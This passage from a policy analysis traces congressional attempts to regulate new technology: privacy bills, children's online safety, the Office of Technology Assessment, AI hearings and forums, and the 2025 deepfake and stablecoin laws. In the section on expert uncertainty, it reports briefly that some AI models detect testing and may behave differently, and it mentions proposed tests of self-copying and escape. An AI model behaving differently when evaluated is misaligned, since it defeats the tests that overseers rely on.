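In 1945 the main problem was that no agency existed to oversee atomic energy. The War Department's bill and Senator McMahon's bill differed chiefly over who would run atomic energy and who could remove them, and this dispute took up most of the ten months of debate. The lack of a model statute caused much less trouble, since the War Department could base its bill on the Manhattan Project and McMahon could draft his in response. Defining what to regulate was also easy, because plutonium and enriched uranium are physical substances that an inspector can weigh. Congress had also already seen the harm the technology could do, in the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

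Recombinant DNA came closer to having a full set of precedents, with an agency in the NIH, a ready text in the guidelines and a reasonably clear definition. But no accident had occurred, so supporters of a law had to argue from a possible harm that looked less likely each month. If a laboratory worker in Cambridge had fallen ill in the summer of 1977, Congress would probably have created the commission Kennedy wanted.

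For the internet, the difficulty was how to define the companies more than the technology. An online service was neither a newspaper nor a bookstore, and judges who had only those two categories reached unwanted results. This gap gave Cox and Wyden a narrow problem to solve, a court case to cite and the support of grateful companies, so it did not delay Congress. The lack of an agency did not hold them back either, because they did not want one, and Cox told the House that he had no wish for "a Federal Computer Commission."

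## The attempts to pass a national online privacy law

If Congress struggles to regulate frontier AI mainly because the subject is new, online privacy should have been much easier. Companies have collected and sold personal data for decades, and millions of Americans have received letters saying hackers stole theirs. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, and California passed a privacy law the same year, so federal drafters had two full laws to copy. They also had an agency with relevant experience, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already brought privacy cases against companies. Members of Congress had been debating privacy bills for about twenty years.

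The United States still has no general federal privacy law, only separate ones for areas such as medical records, bank data and the data of children under 13. Congress came closest to passing a general law in 2022 and 2024.

### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in June 2022 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's senior Republican. At the time, American companies could do almost anything with personal data as long as they disclosed it somewhere in a privacy policy. The bill's central rule, data minimization, would have allowed a company to collect, use or pass on only the data it reasonably needed to provide a service someone had requested or to serve one of 17 listed purposes.

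The bill would also have let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising, which it would have banned for anyone it treated as under 17. Companies would have needed consent before passing on sensitive data, and most could not have used data to discriminate by race or sex. The largest would have had to assess their algorithms for possible harms and send the results to the FTC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022).

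Earlier bills had failed over whether federal law should preempt state privacy laws and whether individuals could sue companies that broke the rules. This time, Democrats accepted preemption, with exceptions for 16 categories of state law and a few named statutes, such as the Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans. Republicans accepted a right to sue, but people would have to notify regulators first, and the right would begin only after a delay, which the committee cut from four years to two.

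On July 20, 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2. The committee's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022) lists the two opponents as Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, both California Democrats. The bill was the first comprehensive consumer privacy bill to get out of committee, according to The Spokesman-Review's *McMorris Rodgers, House Democrats back compromise to pass historic privacy bill*.

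### Why the 2022 bill never reached the House floor

Eshoo had proposed an amendment to make the bill a federal minimum, so that California could keep its stricter rules. Pallone opposed the amendment because he expected the bill to lose Republican support, and the committee voted it down. "I had my head handed to me on a platter," Eshoo said, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022).

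Her side had more power outside the committee. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's privacy agency objected to the bill, and the attorneys general of California and nine other states wrote to Congress. Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022), a campaign group, pointed out that almost 9.4 million people had voted for the state's current law in a 2020 referendum.

Experts disagree about whether Californians would have lost much under the federal bill. Ashkan Soltani, who ran the state's privacy agency, called it weaker than California's law, citing the right to opt out of profiling by AI as an example. Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chairman, thought it stronger than any state law, including California's. Both could be right, since the bill strictly limited data collection but lacked some specific rights that Californians had. California would also have lost much of its power to write new rules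 when companies found new uses for data.

Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, ended the bill's chances on September 1 when she said it did not "guarantee the same essential consumer protections" as California's law, according to Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022). About a fifth of House Democrats came from California, so a floor vote would have divided her party and her own state's delegation. A week before her statement, 48 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups had asked her to hold a vote, but she never did. The committee filed its formal report on December 30, according to LegiScan's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), and the bill expired when that Congress ended four days later.

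The bill would probably have failed in the Senate anyway. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said it had "major enforcement holes." She wanted a broader right to sue and limits on forced arbitration, in which a contract sends customers' complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. She told Communications Daily (2022) that the bill's supporters would not get preemption of state laws without strong enforcement. Her own bill would have overridden only weaker state laws.

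Many of Cantwell's usual allies thought she was making a mistake. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said that Cantwell should bring up the House bill in her committee and strengthen it there, but Cantwell never held a markup. Leibowitz said that civil rights groups and trial lawyers had backed the compromise partly because they expected to have less bargaining power the next year, when Ted Cruz was due to become the committee's senior Republican.

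Two Democrats stopped the bill while their party controlled both chambers, and both said it was too weak. Lobbying alone doesn't easily explain this, because the Los Angeles Times described wide support for the bill in the tech industry. Skeptics suspected that companies mainly wanted to get rid of California's law. Other businesses were less supportive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had told senators in June that it would "strongly oppose" any bill with a blanket right to sue, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Against Private Right of Action in Privacy Legislation* (2022).

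### The American Privacy Rights Act and its canceled markup

McMorris Rodgers became chair of the House committee in 2023, and in April 2024 she and Cantwell released a draft. The two main obstacles of 2022 were gone, since Cantwell was now a co-author and Pelosi was no longer Speaker.

The new bill kept data minimization and preemption but moved toward Cantwell's position on enforcement. The right to sue would begin immediately, and companies could not force arbitration in cases involving a minor or a substantial privacy harm. The bill exempted small businesses. At a hearing that month, every witness agreed that this was the best chance of passing a privacy law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024).

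California's privacy agency objected that the act's preemption clause would stop states from giving people stronger privacy rights than the act did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared that states could still impose stricter rules, because the clause displaced only state rules "covered by" the act, and a court might read those words narrowly.

On June 20 the committee published a draft that dropped the civil rights protections and the duties on algorithms. Pallone, by then the senior Democrat, accepted these changes, which moved the bill toward Republican positions. But civil rights and privacy groups attacked the draft, and many Republicans still disliked the right to sue. McMorris Rodgers and her colleagues formally introduced the bill on June 25, two days before the scheduled markup (Hunton, *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates*, 2024). On June 26 a coalition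 of business associations complained that the bill would create more than ten new grounds for private lawsuits (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024).

That same day, Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise arranged a meeting with the committee's Republicans and left out McMorris Rodgers, the committee's chair. The next morning, a Republican staff member called off the markup five minutes before it was due to start, as members and spectators were entering the committee room. Eshoo and the Republican Russ Fulcher found out at the same time as the public, according to *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*, a report by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association that had a reporter there.

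Scalise had told a reporter the day before that members had raised concerns "for months," and he singled out the right to sue. The Hill's *Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition* noted that the bill already included the preemption Republicans had asked for. The Chamber welcomed the cancellation within hours.

House leaders and business groups wanted the same outcome and got it, but the evidence doesn't show that lobbying caused it. The leaders' main objection was also the Chamber's, but Republicans have opposed new rights to sue on many subjects for decades, and the objection was already months old when the letter was sent on June 26. Cantwell announced a Senate markup for July, but it never took place. The bill expired in January 2025, when McMorris Rodgers retired from Congress.

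### The bargain over preemption and enforcement

Business groups most want a single national rule, and consumer groups most want a rule that individuals can enforce in court. A law could do both, but attempts at this compromise keep failing because each side would rather have no federal law than the other's preferred version, and because some people with the power to block a law dislike the compromise.

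The table below scores each outcome against having no federal law. The numbers are invented, and only their signs matter.

| Outcome | Business groups | Consumer groups | California officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preemption, no right to sue | +3 | −2 | −3 |
| Preemption and a right to sue | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Federal floor and a right to sue | −3 | +3 | +1 |

Every possible law leaves at least one group worse off than it is now. If each group has an ally who can stop a bill, nothing passes, even when a large majority of legislators would vote for the compromise in the third row. California's officials had such an ally in Pelosi in 2022, and business groups had Johnson and Scalise in 2024.

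The table makes each group look more united than it was. Microsoft spoke well of the 2024 draft while the Chamber fought it, and Cantwell rated the 2022 compromise far lower than most consumer groups did.

The scores should also have shifted over time. As the patchwork of state laws that companies complain about grows, having no federal law should get worse for them, until even one that allows lawsuits looks attractive. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the House committee voted in 2022, and 22 had them by June 2026. Yet business groups did not soften their position. One likely reason is that they found many of the new laws acceptable. After the 2024 cancellation, the Chamber held up as models the laws of Texas and Virginia, which don't let individuals sue. EPIC's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* attributes the spread of such laws in red and blue states to the influence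 of big tech companies.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Bills to protect children online had more support than a general privacy law, but they ran into similar trouble. The Kids Online Safety Act would give social media platforms a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024, together with an update to the children's privacy law (Miller, 2024, *Child Online Safety Law Clears the US Senate*). The three opponents, Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Ron Wyden, feared that it would lead to censorship, according to the National Law Review's *KOSA and COPPA 2.0 Voted Out of the Senate* (2024). The House committee had planned to consider the bill at the markup canceled in June, and it approved a weaker version that September. Johnson shared some of the worries about free speech and never brought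 it to the floor.

### Where the privacy and child safety bills stand in December 2026

House Republicans wrote their next privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats, and John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced it in April 2026. It would preempt all state laws related to its provisions. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and individuals would have no right to sue. Companies would have to limit data collection to what they need for the purposes they disclose, which critics consider almost no limit.

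At a hearing in June, Pallone said the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and stop Californians from deleting their data from all data brokers in one step. Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chair, presented the bill as an alternative to the European regulation. "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to regulate," he said, as quoted in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). So legislators can also use a model statute to show what they don't want to do.

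The SECURE Data Act corresponds to the second row of the table. Republicans could pass it in the House on their own, but they would need Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate. It was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026), and there was no sign of a markup by early December.

The children's bills have got further. A House package called the KIDS Act left committee in March 2026 with only Republican votes, because Democrats thought it would override too many state laws. In June, Guthrie and Pallone announced a deal. A person close to the talks told Roll Call that it added privacy protections and made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed (*Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill*, 2026). The House passed the package a week later. This is the best evidence that the parties can agree on preemption when a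 bill is narrow and meant to protect children.

The Senate, however, wants a different bill. Its Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act on August 5 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The chambers disagree about the duty of care, and several senators have called the House package "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The chambers had not visibly resolved their disagreement by early December, and both bills expire in January.

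### What carries over to frontier AI

Lawmakers had nearly every kind of precedent for online privacy that they lack for frontier AI, but Congress still did not pass a national privacy law. The precedents may have made a federal law harder to pass, because California's officials and voters already had a state statute that they could lose. The main dispute was over who could sue. Neither bill failed because members misunderstood the technology, although McMorris Rodgers complained in 2024 of "confusion and misrepresentation" about hers.

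The fight over preemption carries over most directly from privacy to AI. California now has a frontier AI law to defend, and Cantwell has the same position on preemption for AI as she did for privacy. The Obernolte–Trahan proposal would limit preemption to three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 privacy bill had such a limit. It partly answers the complaint that preemption would stop states from responding to new technology, though states would have to trust Congress not to extend it.

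The right to sue should matter less for frontier AI, because a law would apply to only a handful of developers. The privacy bills covered most businesses and many nonprofits, so the prospect of lawsuits alarmed companies in every member's district. A public agency is also the natural enforcer for frontier AI, since a developer's failure to publish a safety report injures nobody in particular, whereas privacy violations have identifiable victims, often millions of them.

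The failure to pass a national privacy law shows that familiar harms and model statutes are not enough to produce a law, but it is weaker evidence about whether they help at all. Congress might still find it easier to regulate frontier AI if it had them. The privacy negotiators knew what they were giving up and getting in a compromise, because they could look at how companies had responded to the rules in Europe and California.

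## Technical advice to Congress, from the Office of Technology Assessment to the AI forums

The legislators who wrote the failed privacy bills understood their subject. Frontier AI is harder to understand, so a lack of expertise could do more damage. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, as saying that Congress must "dramatically increase" its knowledge before it can legislate meaningfully. The federation grew out of the group that fought the May-Johnson bill in 1945, and it now wants Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised members on new technologies until 1995.

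Between May 2023 and December 2024, senators and representatives also held hearings, closed forums and task force meetings with hundreds of experts to learn about AI.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

In the 1960s, a congressional committee that wanted to know whether a new weapon or spacecraft would work usually had to ask the people who wanted to build it. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that Congress relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money." Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 to get its own advice. Many members also wanted to win back power from President Richard Nixon, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service.

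A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the office's policies and appointed its director. Ten outside experts sat on an advisory council. Only a committee chair, the board or the director could start a study, so an ordinary member who wanted one had to persuade one of them.

OTA's budget grew from an initial $2 million to $21.3 million by 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 for the office's last decade, and contractors did much of the specialist work. Over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

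For a full assessment, a small staff team worked out the questions with the committee and recruited an advisory panel of people who disagreed, such as company engineers, academic critics and consumer advocates. Contractors wrote papers on technical points. The team then drafted a report and sent it to outside reviewers. The final text, often 100 to 300 pages long, set out several options for Congress and the likely effects of each but did not recommend one. The process could take 18 months or more.

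The Office of Technology Assessment took years to earn both parties' trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how the office recovered. Board members stopped choosing staff and panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of party fights.

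In 1984 the Pentagon asked Gibbons to withdraw a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who had concluded that a near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles was too unlikely to guide policy. Gibbons had three outside analysts review the paper, and when they praised it, he refused to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that all three were already unsympathetic to missile defense. Congress kept funding the missile defense program for years, though usually with less than President Ronald Reagan wanted.

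Other OTA advice had more effect. In 1983 OTA reported that scientists had not shown that lie detectors were a valid way to screen employees. Congress banned most private employers from using them in 1988. The labor unions that lobbied for the ban probably deserve much of the credit, but OTA's report gave them a neutral source to cite.

### Why Congress stopped funding it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 on a promise to shrink the government, starting with Congress. The new House majority cut its committee staff by about a third. It also decided to stop funding OTA, and the office closed in September 1995.

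Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the House spending bill, argued that other agencies were doing the same studies, though he told the House, "I admit OTA has done a good job." Critics had better grounds for complaining that the office was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, later said that OTA's reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions.

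Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to save the office's function by moving it to the Congressional Research Service, with about 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million. The House agreed, but the Senate Appropriations Committee thought the merger would harm the research service, and the final law did not include the move.

OTA's neutrality explains better than conservative hostility alone why a respected office was so easy to cut. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA had survived by staying neutral, since it served committees with opposing views. But neutrality also meant that no faction depended on it. Goldman thinks it closed because too few members had ever used it. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames the closure on conservative hostility to independent expertise.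 Many Republicans did resent the missile defense paper, but Houghton, Henry Hyde and Charles Grassley, all Republicans, defended the office.

The history of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) complicates the argument that Congress struggles to regulate AI because it lacks technical expertise. Congress chose to give up its advisers because most members did not value the advice enough to pay for it. It has never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

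### What replaced the office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gradually took over part of the work. It published its first technology assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and other body measurements at the border, and had completed 16 by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team of 49 people, with plans for up to 140. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports, citing GAO, that the agency published close to 40 assessments between 2019 and September 2025. GAO also publishes short explainers, including two pages on AI agents.

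GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, says the agency can meet almost any need Congress has in this area. But its science team shares a budget with GAO's auditors, so it is vulnerable when the agency's funding is threatened. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting that funding nearly in half. GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that the cut would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs, 63 percent of the total, and undo the agency's build-up of scientific expertise, MeriTalk reported. The proposal failed, according to ArcaMax, but the agency is shrinking anyway. GAO asked for $860 million for fiscal 2027, which would support 3,210 staff, about 10 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024.

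The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports, usually much faster than OTA did. In March 2026 its parent, the Library of Congress, asked for another $5.4 million for an AI system to help the service prepare briefings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

Outside groups also lend Congress experts. TechCongress, a fellowship program, places technologists in members' offices. Outside funders pay for this help, so it is free to the offices. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI fellows in important congressional offices through the Horizon Institute. Critics feared that the fellows would steer members' attention toward distant catastrophes and away from present harms. Horizon said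 it did not direct their work.

### What studies of congressional capacity found

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of whether it needed more scientific advice. The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent research body, published the results a year later. Committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and by more on some committees that handle science. The number of hearings fell by 63 percent between the 1979–80 and 2015–16 Congresses. Members' personal offices were spending more of their fixed budgets on answering constituents, which left fewer people to work on policy.

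Low pay makes it hard for Congress to keep good staff. Starting in 2011, the House made three consecutive annual cuts to the allowance from which members pay their aides, then raised it by 21 percent in 2022. Until 2021, an aide could earn no more than about $174,000, roughly a member's salary. Speaker Nancy Pelosi raised the maximum to $199,300 that year and later set a minimum of $45,000. Experienced AI researchers can earn several times that maximum at a frontier developer.

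Better staffing seems to help. Crosson, Lorenz, Volden and Wiseman found in a chapter of *Congress Overwhelmed* (2020) that House members with more experienced legislative aides were more effective at getting bills through. This may be partly because effective members attract better aides. Experienced aides also don't necessarily increase the number of laws, since they may help one member's bill pass instead of another's.

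Members of Congress who don't use AI can still produce competent technology bills if they have the right staff. More than two dozen members and governors told Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, that they had never or rarely used AI. One was Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who replied that "you don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated." Pallone co-wrote the 2022 privacy bill, which had detailed rules on algorithms. Trying the most capable systems would probably help members, but Senate offices are allowed to use only chatbots, not the more advanced tools at the center of the safety debate, according to McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*.

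Many aides use chatbots to draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Moon (2026), in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, recounts Politico's finding that the House lawyers who turn members' ideas into legal text are swamped with AI-written bills full of errors. This is a sign of overworked offices, though a lawyer can usually fix a drafting error.

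### Attempts to revive the Office of Technology Assessment

In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to reopen OTA, but the Senate removed the money. A bill to modernize the office had 51 cosponsors in that Congress, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after, all but one of them Democrats. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked again for $6 million.

On October 29, 2026, Mark Takano of California introduced a new version of the bill with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. It would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and require it to answer members' questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint that OTA was slow. Scientists could join for up to a year while on leave from universities or companies. The bill provides no money (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). Even the $6 million in earlier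 requests is only about a sixth of OTA's highest budget in 2019 dollars, and less than 0.1 percent of what Congress spends on the legislative branch.

Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, made a good case for the Office of Technology Assessment in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Casten said he could judge energy technologies but not cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. Electing more scientists would not solve this, because each would know only one or two fields.

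Takano's bill had little chance of passing before its expiry in January 2027. In July 2026 a congressional commission, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, was seeking sponsors for two draft bills that proposed smaller reforms building on what exists. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make GAO's science team permanent in law. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a science adviser to Congress with a five-year term, an idea from the 2019 study.

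### Sam Altman's testimony and the licensing proposal of 2023

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would check that companies complied.

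Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, also wanted an agency, and he wanted AI systems to undergo a safety review before wide release, as drugs do. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for specific risky uses instead. Senators were alarmed enough to listen. Josh Hawley compared AI to the atomic bomb, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

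In September, Hawley and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, published a one-page outline for a law. Companies building advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a license. A license would require programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The outline also called for letting people sue over harms, limiting exports of advanced models and chips, and telling users when they are dealing with AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing at a hearing a few days later.

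The senators had precedents for the form of a law, since almost every part of it had a model in existing law. The Food and Drug Administration approves drugs before sale, and manufacturers must report serious side effects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. The Commerce Department already controlled exports of some AI chips.

The precedents fit less well in substance, because there was no agreement on what to test in a general-purpose model or what result should lead to a company losing its license. A company seeking approval for a drug has to show in controlled trials that the drug treats a named disease and that its side effects are acceptable, and a reactor's designers can calculate what happens if a pump fails. Some critics also thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Microsoft from smaller rivals and from developers who give their models away.

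The outline did not become a bill in that Congress, so no committee voted on it. Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill on testing has not advanced either.

### The AI Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings would take too long. With Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he organized nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. After a general first meeting, the forums covered innovation, jobs, high-risk uses, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, catastrophic risks, and national security. More than 150 people took part in the forums, which were closed to the public and press.

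More than 60 senators attended the first forum. About half of the 20 or so guests ran or had run technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The rest included union leaders, civil rights advocates, a film industry lobbyist and a few researchers. Industry's share was well above the 37 percent that Stanford HAI found for AI hearings in the present Congress. Later forums had fewer celebrities and more academics and advocates.

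Schumer asked the guests at the first forum whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, an easy question to agree on, and all of them raised their hands. Senators could submit questions only in writing that day, and Elizabeth Warren and Hawley objected to meeting powerful executives behind closed doors. Outsiders could not check what the companies had told the Senate, although private meetings can make people more candid.

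The four organizers published their conclusions in May 2024 in a roadmap titled *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Its most specific recommendation was to raise federal spending on nonmilitary AI research to at least $32 billion a year. The organizers also supported a national privacy law, action against intimate deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people), and better methods for testing AI systems. They asked committees to work out when it might be necessary to require developers to test their models before release. In a "shadow report" published in response, a coalition of advocacy groups accused the senators of favoring the industry and leaving the hard questions open.

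A national commission on AI and security, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had recommended the same $32 billion figure in 2021. Congress adopted some of the commission's other proposals but did not provide the money. Three years later, after holding nine forums, senators repeated the commission's main spending request, and Congress again did not fund it.

Committees took up parts of the roadmap. On the day it came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections, but a Republican objected when Amy Klobuchar later tried to pass two of them without a formal vote. In July 2024 the Commerce Committee approved a bill to give legal standing to the AI Safety Institute, a government office that tested models. Committees in both chambers approved a bill to give university researchers access to computing power. None of these bills became law.

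The computing bill put no duties on developers, had sponsors from both parties and followed from the kind of study that reformers want. Schumer controlled the Senate schedule and never gave it a floor vote. He may have had good reasons, with an election coming and other bills waiting, but he can't have lacked information.

### The House task force report

In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to conduct the House's own study of AI. Its chairman, Obernolte, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and his Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, has a degree in computer science.

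The task force published 66 findings and 89 recommendations in December 2024. Its members advised Congress to proceed in steps and to ask first whether a problem was new or already covered by existing law. They wanted agencies that knew a field, such as medicine or finance, to regulate AI within it, and did not propose a licensing agency. They supported work on technical standards and evaluation, and saw too little evidence of danger to justify restricting models that anyone can download. On preemption, they recommended a study of existing federal and state rules.

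That Congress ended a few weeks later. In 2025 the next Congress banned the publication of intimate deepfakes, which fit the task force's advice to address proven harms and help victims, but the bill's sponsors had introduced it six months before the report. By December 2026 Congress had passed no law based on the task force's more general advice on frontier models, though Obernolte drew on the task force experience in his own bill.

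### Does a lack of expertise explain the inaction?

Congress depends on companies for information. In 2026 lobbyists for AI developers circulated their own draft bills. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A member would need technical help to judge whether anyone could establish such a risk before a model's release, but could decide without it whether 50 casualties is the right threshold, which is a political question.

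Altman's advice shows the danger of relying on interested experts. In 2023 he asked for licenses, but in May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but senators had no technical office of their own to assess whether his reversal reflected new science or only a change in politics.

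Still, Congress regulates many things that few members understand. In December 2020 it ordered an 85 percent cut, over about 15 years, in hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. Members set the schedule and told the Environmental Protection Agency to work out the details, so they did not have to learn the chemistry. Chemical companies supported the law, partly because they were already selling substitutes.

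Delegating like this has become riskier since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but must do so more clearly. Good technical drafting therefore matters more, especially for a subject that changes as quickly as AI.

Congress also has members who know the field. Besides Obernolte and Lieu, Don Beyer of Virginia went back to school in his seventies for a master's degree in machine learning, and Bill Foster of Illinois is a physicist. All four have worked on AI legislation. But Johnson decides which bills get a vote, and he said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used AI. Better advice might change his view, but his stated objection is that companies can regulate themselves, not that the bills are hard to understand.

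The study period did not help even the easier bills, which suggests that missing knowledge is not the main obstacle. Weak technical capacity probably does more harm earlier in the process. Members without their own staff to test arguments start from company drafts, take longer to settle details and find it easier to put off decisions.

### What the experts do not know

Some of the disagreements senators heard were between people who already understood how the models worked, so more technical advice would not have settled them. At the forum on catastrophic risks in December 2023, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, warned that systems smarter than people could cause human extinction and called for international limits on their development. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's main AI research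 team, thought such fears were exaggerated and worried that safety rules would stifle open-source software.

A model's danger is hard to measure even for a specific threat. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can ask it expert questions about viruses, but a good score does not show that a beginner could follow its advice in a laboratory. A trial with beginners is slow and expensive, and developers may have released a better model by the time it ends. A poor score is also hard to interpret, since testers may have failed to find the prompts or tools that bring out the model's full ability. Some models also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently.

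The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting choice between acting early and waiting for proof an "evidence dilemma." Collingridge described the same problem, and briefing legislators cannot remove it.

This kind of uncertainty is a stronger objection to licensing than to disclosure. Congressional proposals moved away from licensing after 2023, and in 2024 both chambers recommended work on testing methods instead. Members may have learned that nobody could yet write the test a license would require. But companies also turned against licensing in these years, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from better understanding.

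In 2023, an office like OTA could have identified which of the disagreements between Bourgon and Ng an experiment might settle, though it could not have told senators who was right. A committee could then have paid for the experiment or required companies to run it.

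## Two technology bills that became law in 2025: intimate deepfakes and stablecoins

In 2025, with no technology office to advise it, Congress passed two laws on new technology within three months. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May, bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The GENIUS Act, which he signed in July, regulates stablecoins, digital tokens that a company promises to redeem for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. Both bills had to get past the same leaders, committees and filibuster as any bill on frontier AI would.

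### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish such an image, a common form of blackmail, is also a crime.

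Websites and apps that mainly host users' posts must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty, which began on May 19, 2026. Newsroom America reported that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites that week. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains what victims can do if a site misses the deadline.

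The deepfake law avoids having to define AI by defining a "digital forgery" as an intimate image, made by any technical means, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. That definition will still work when today's image generators are obsolete. A bill on frontier models can't easily copy this approach, because it is meant to impose duties on developers before anyone has been harmed.

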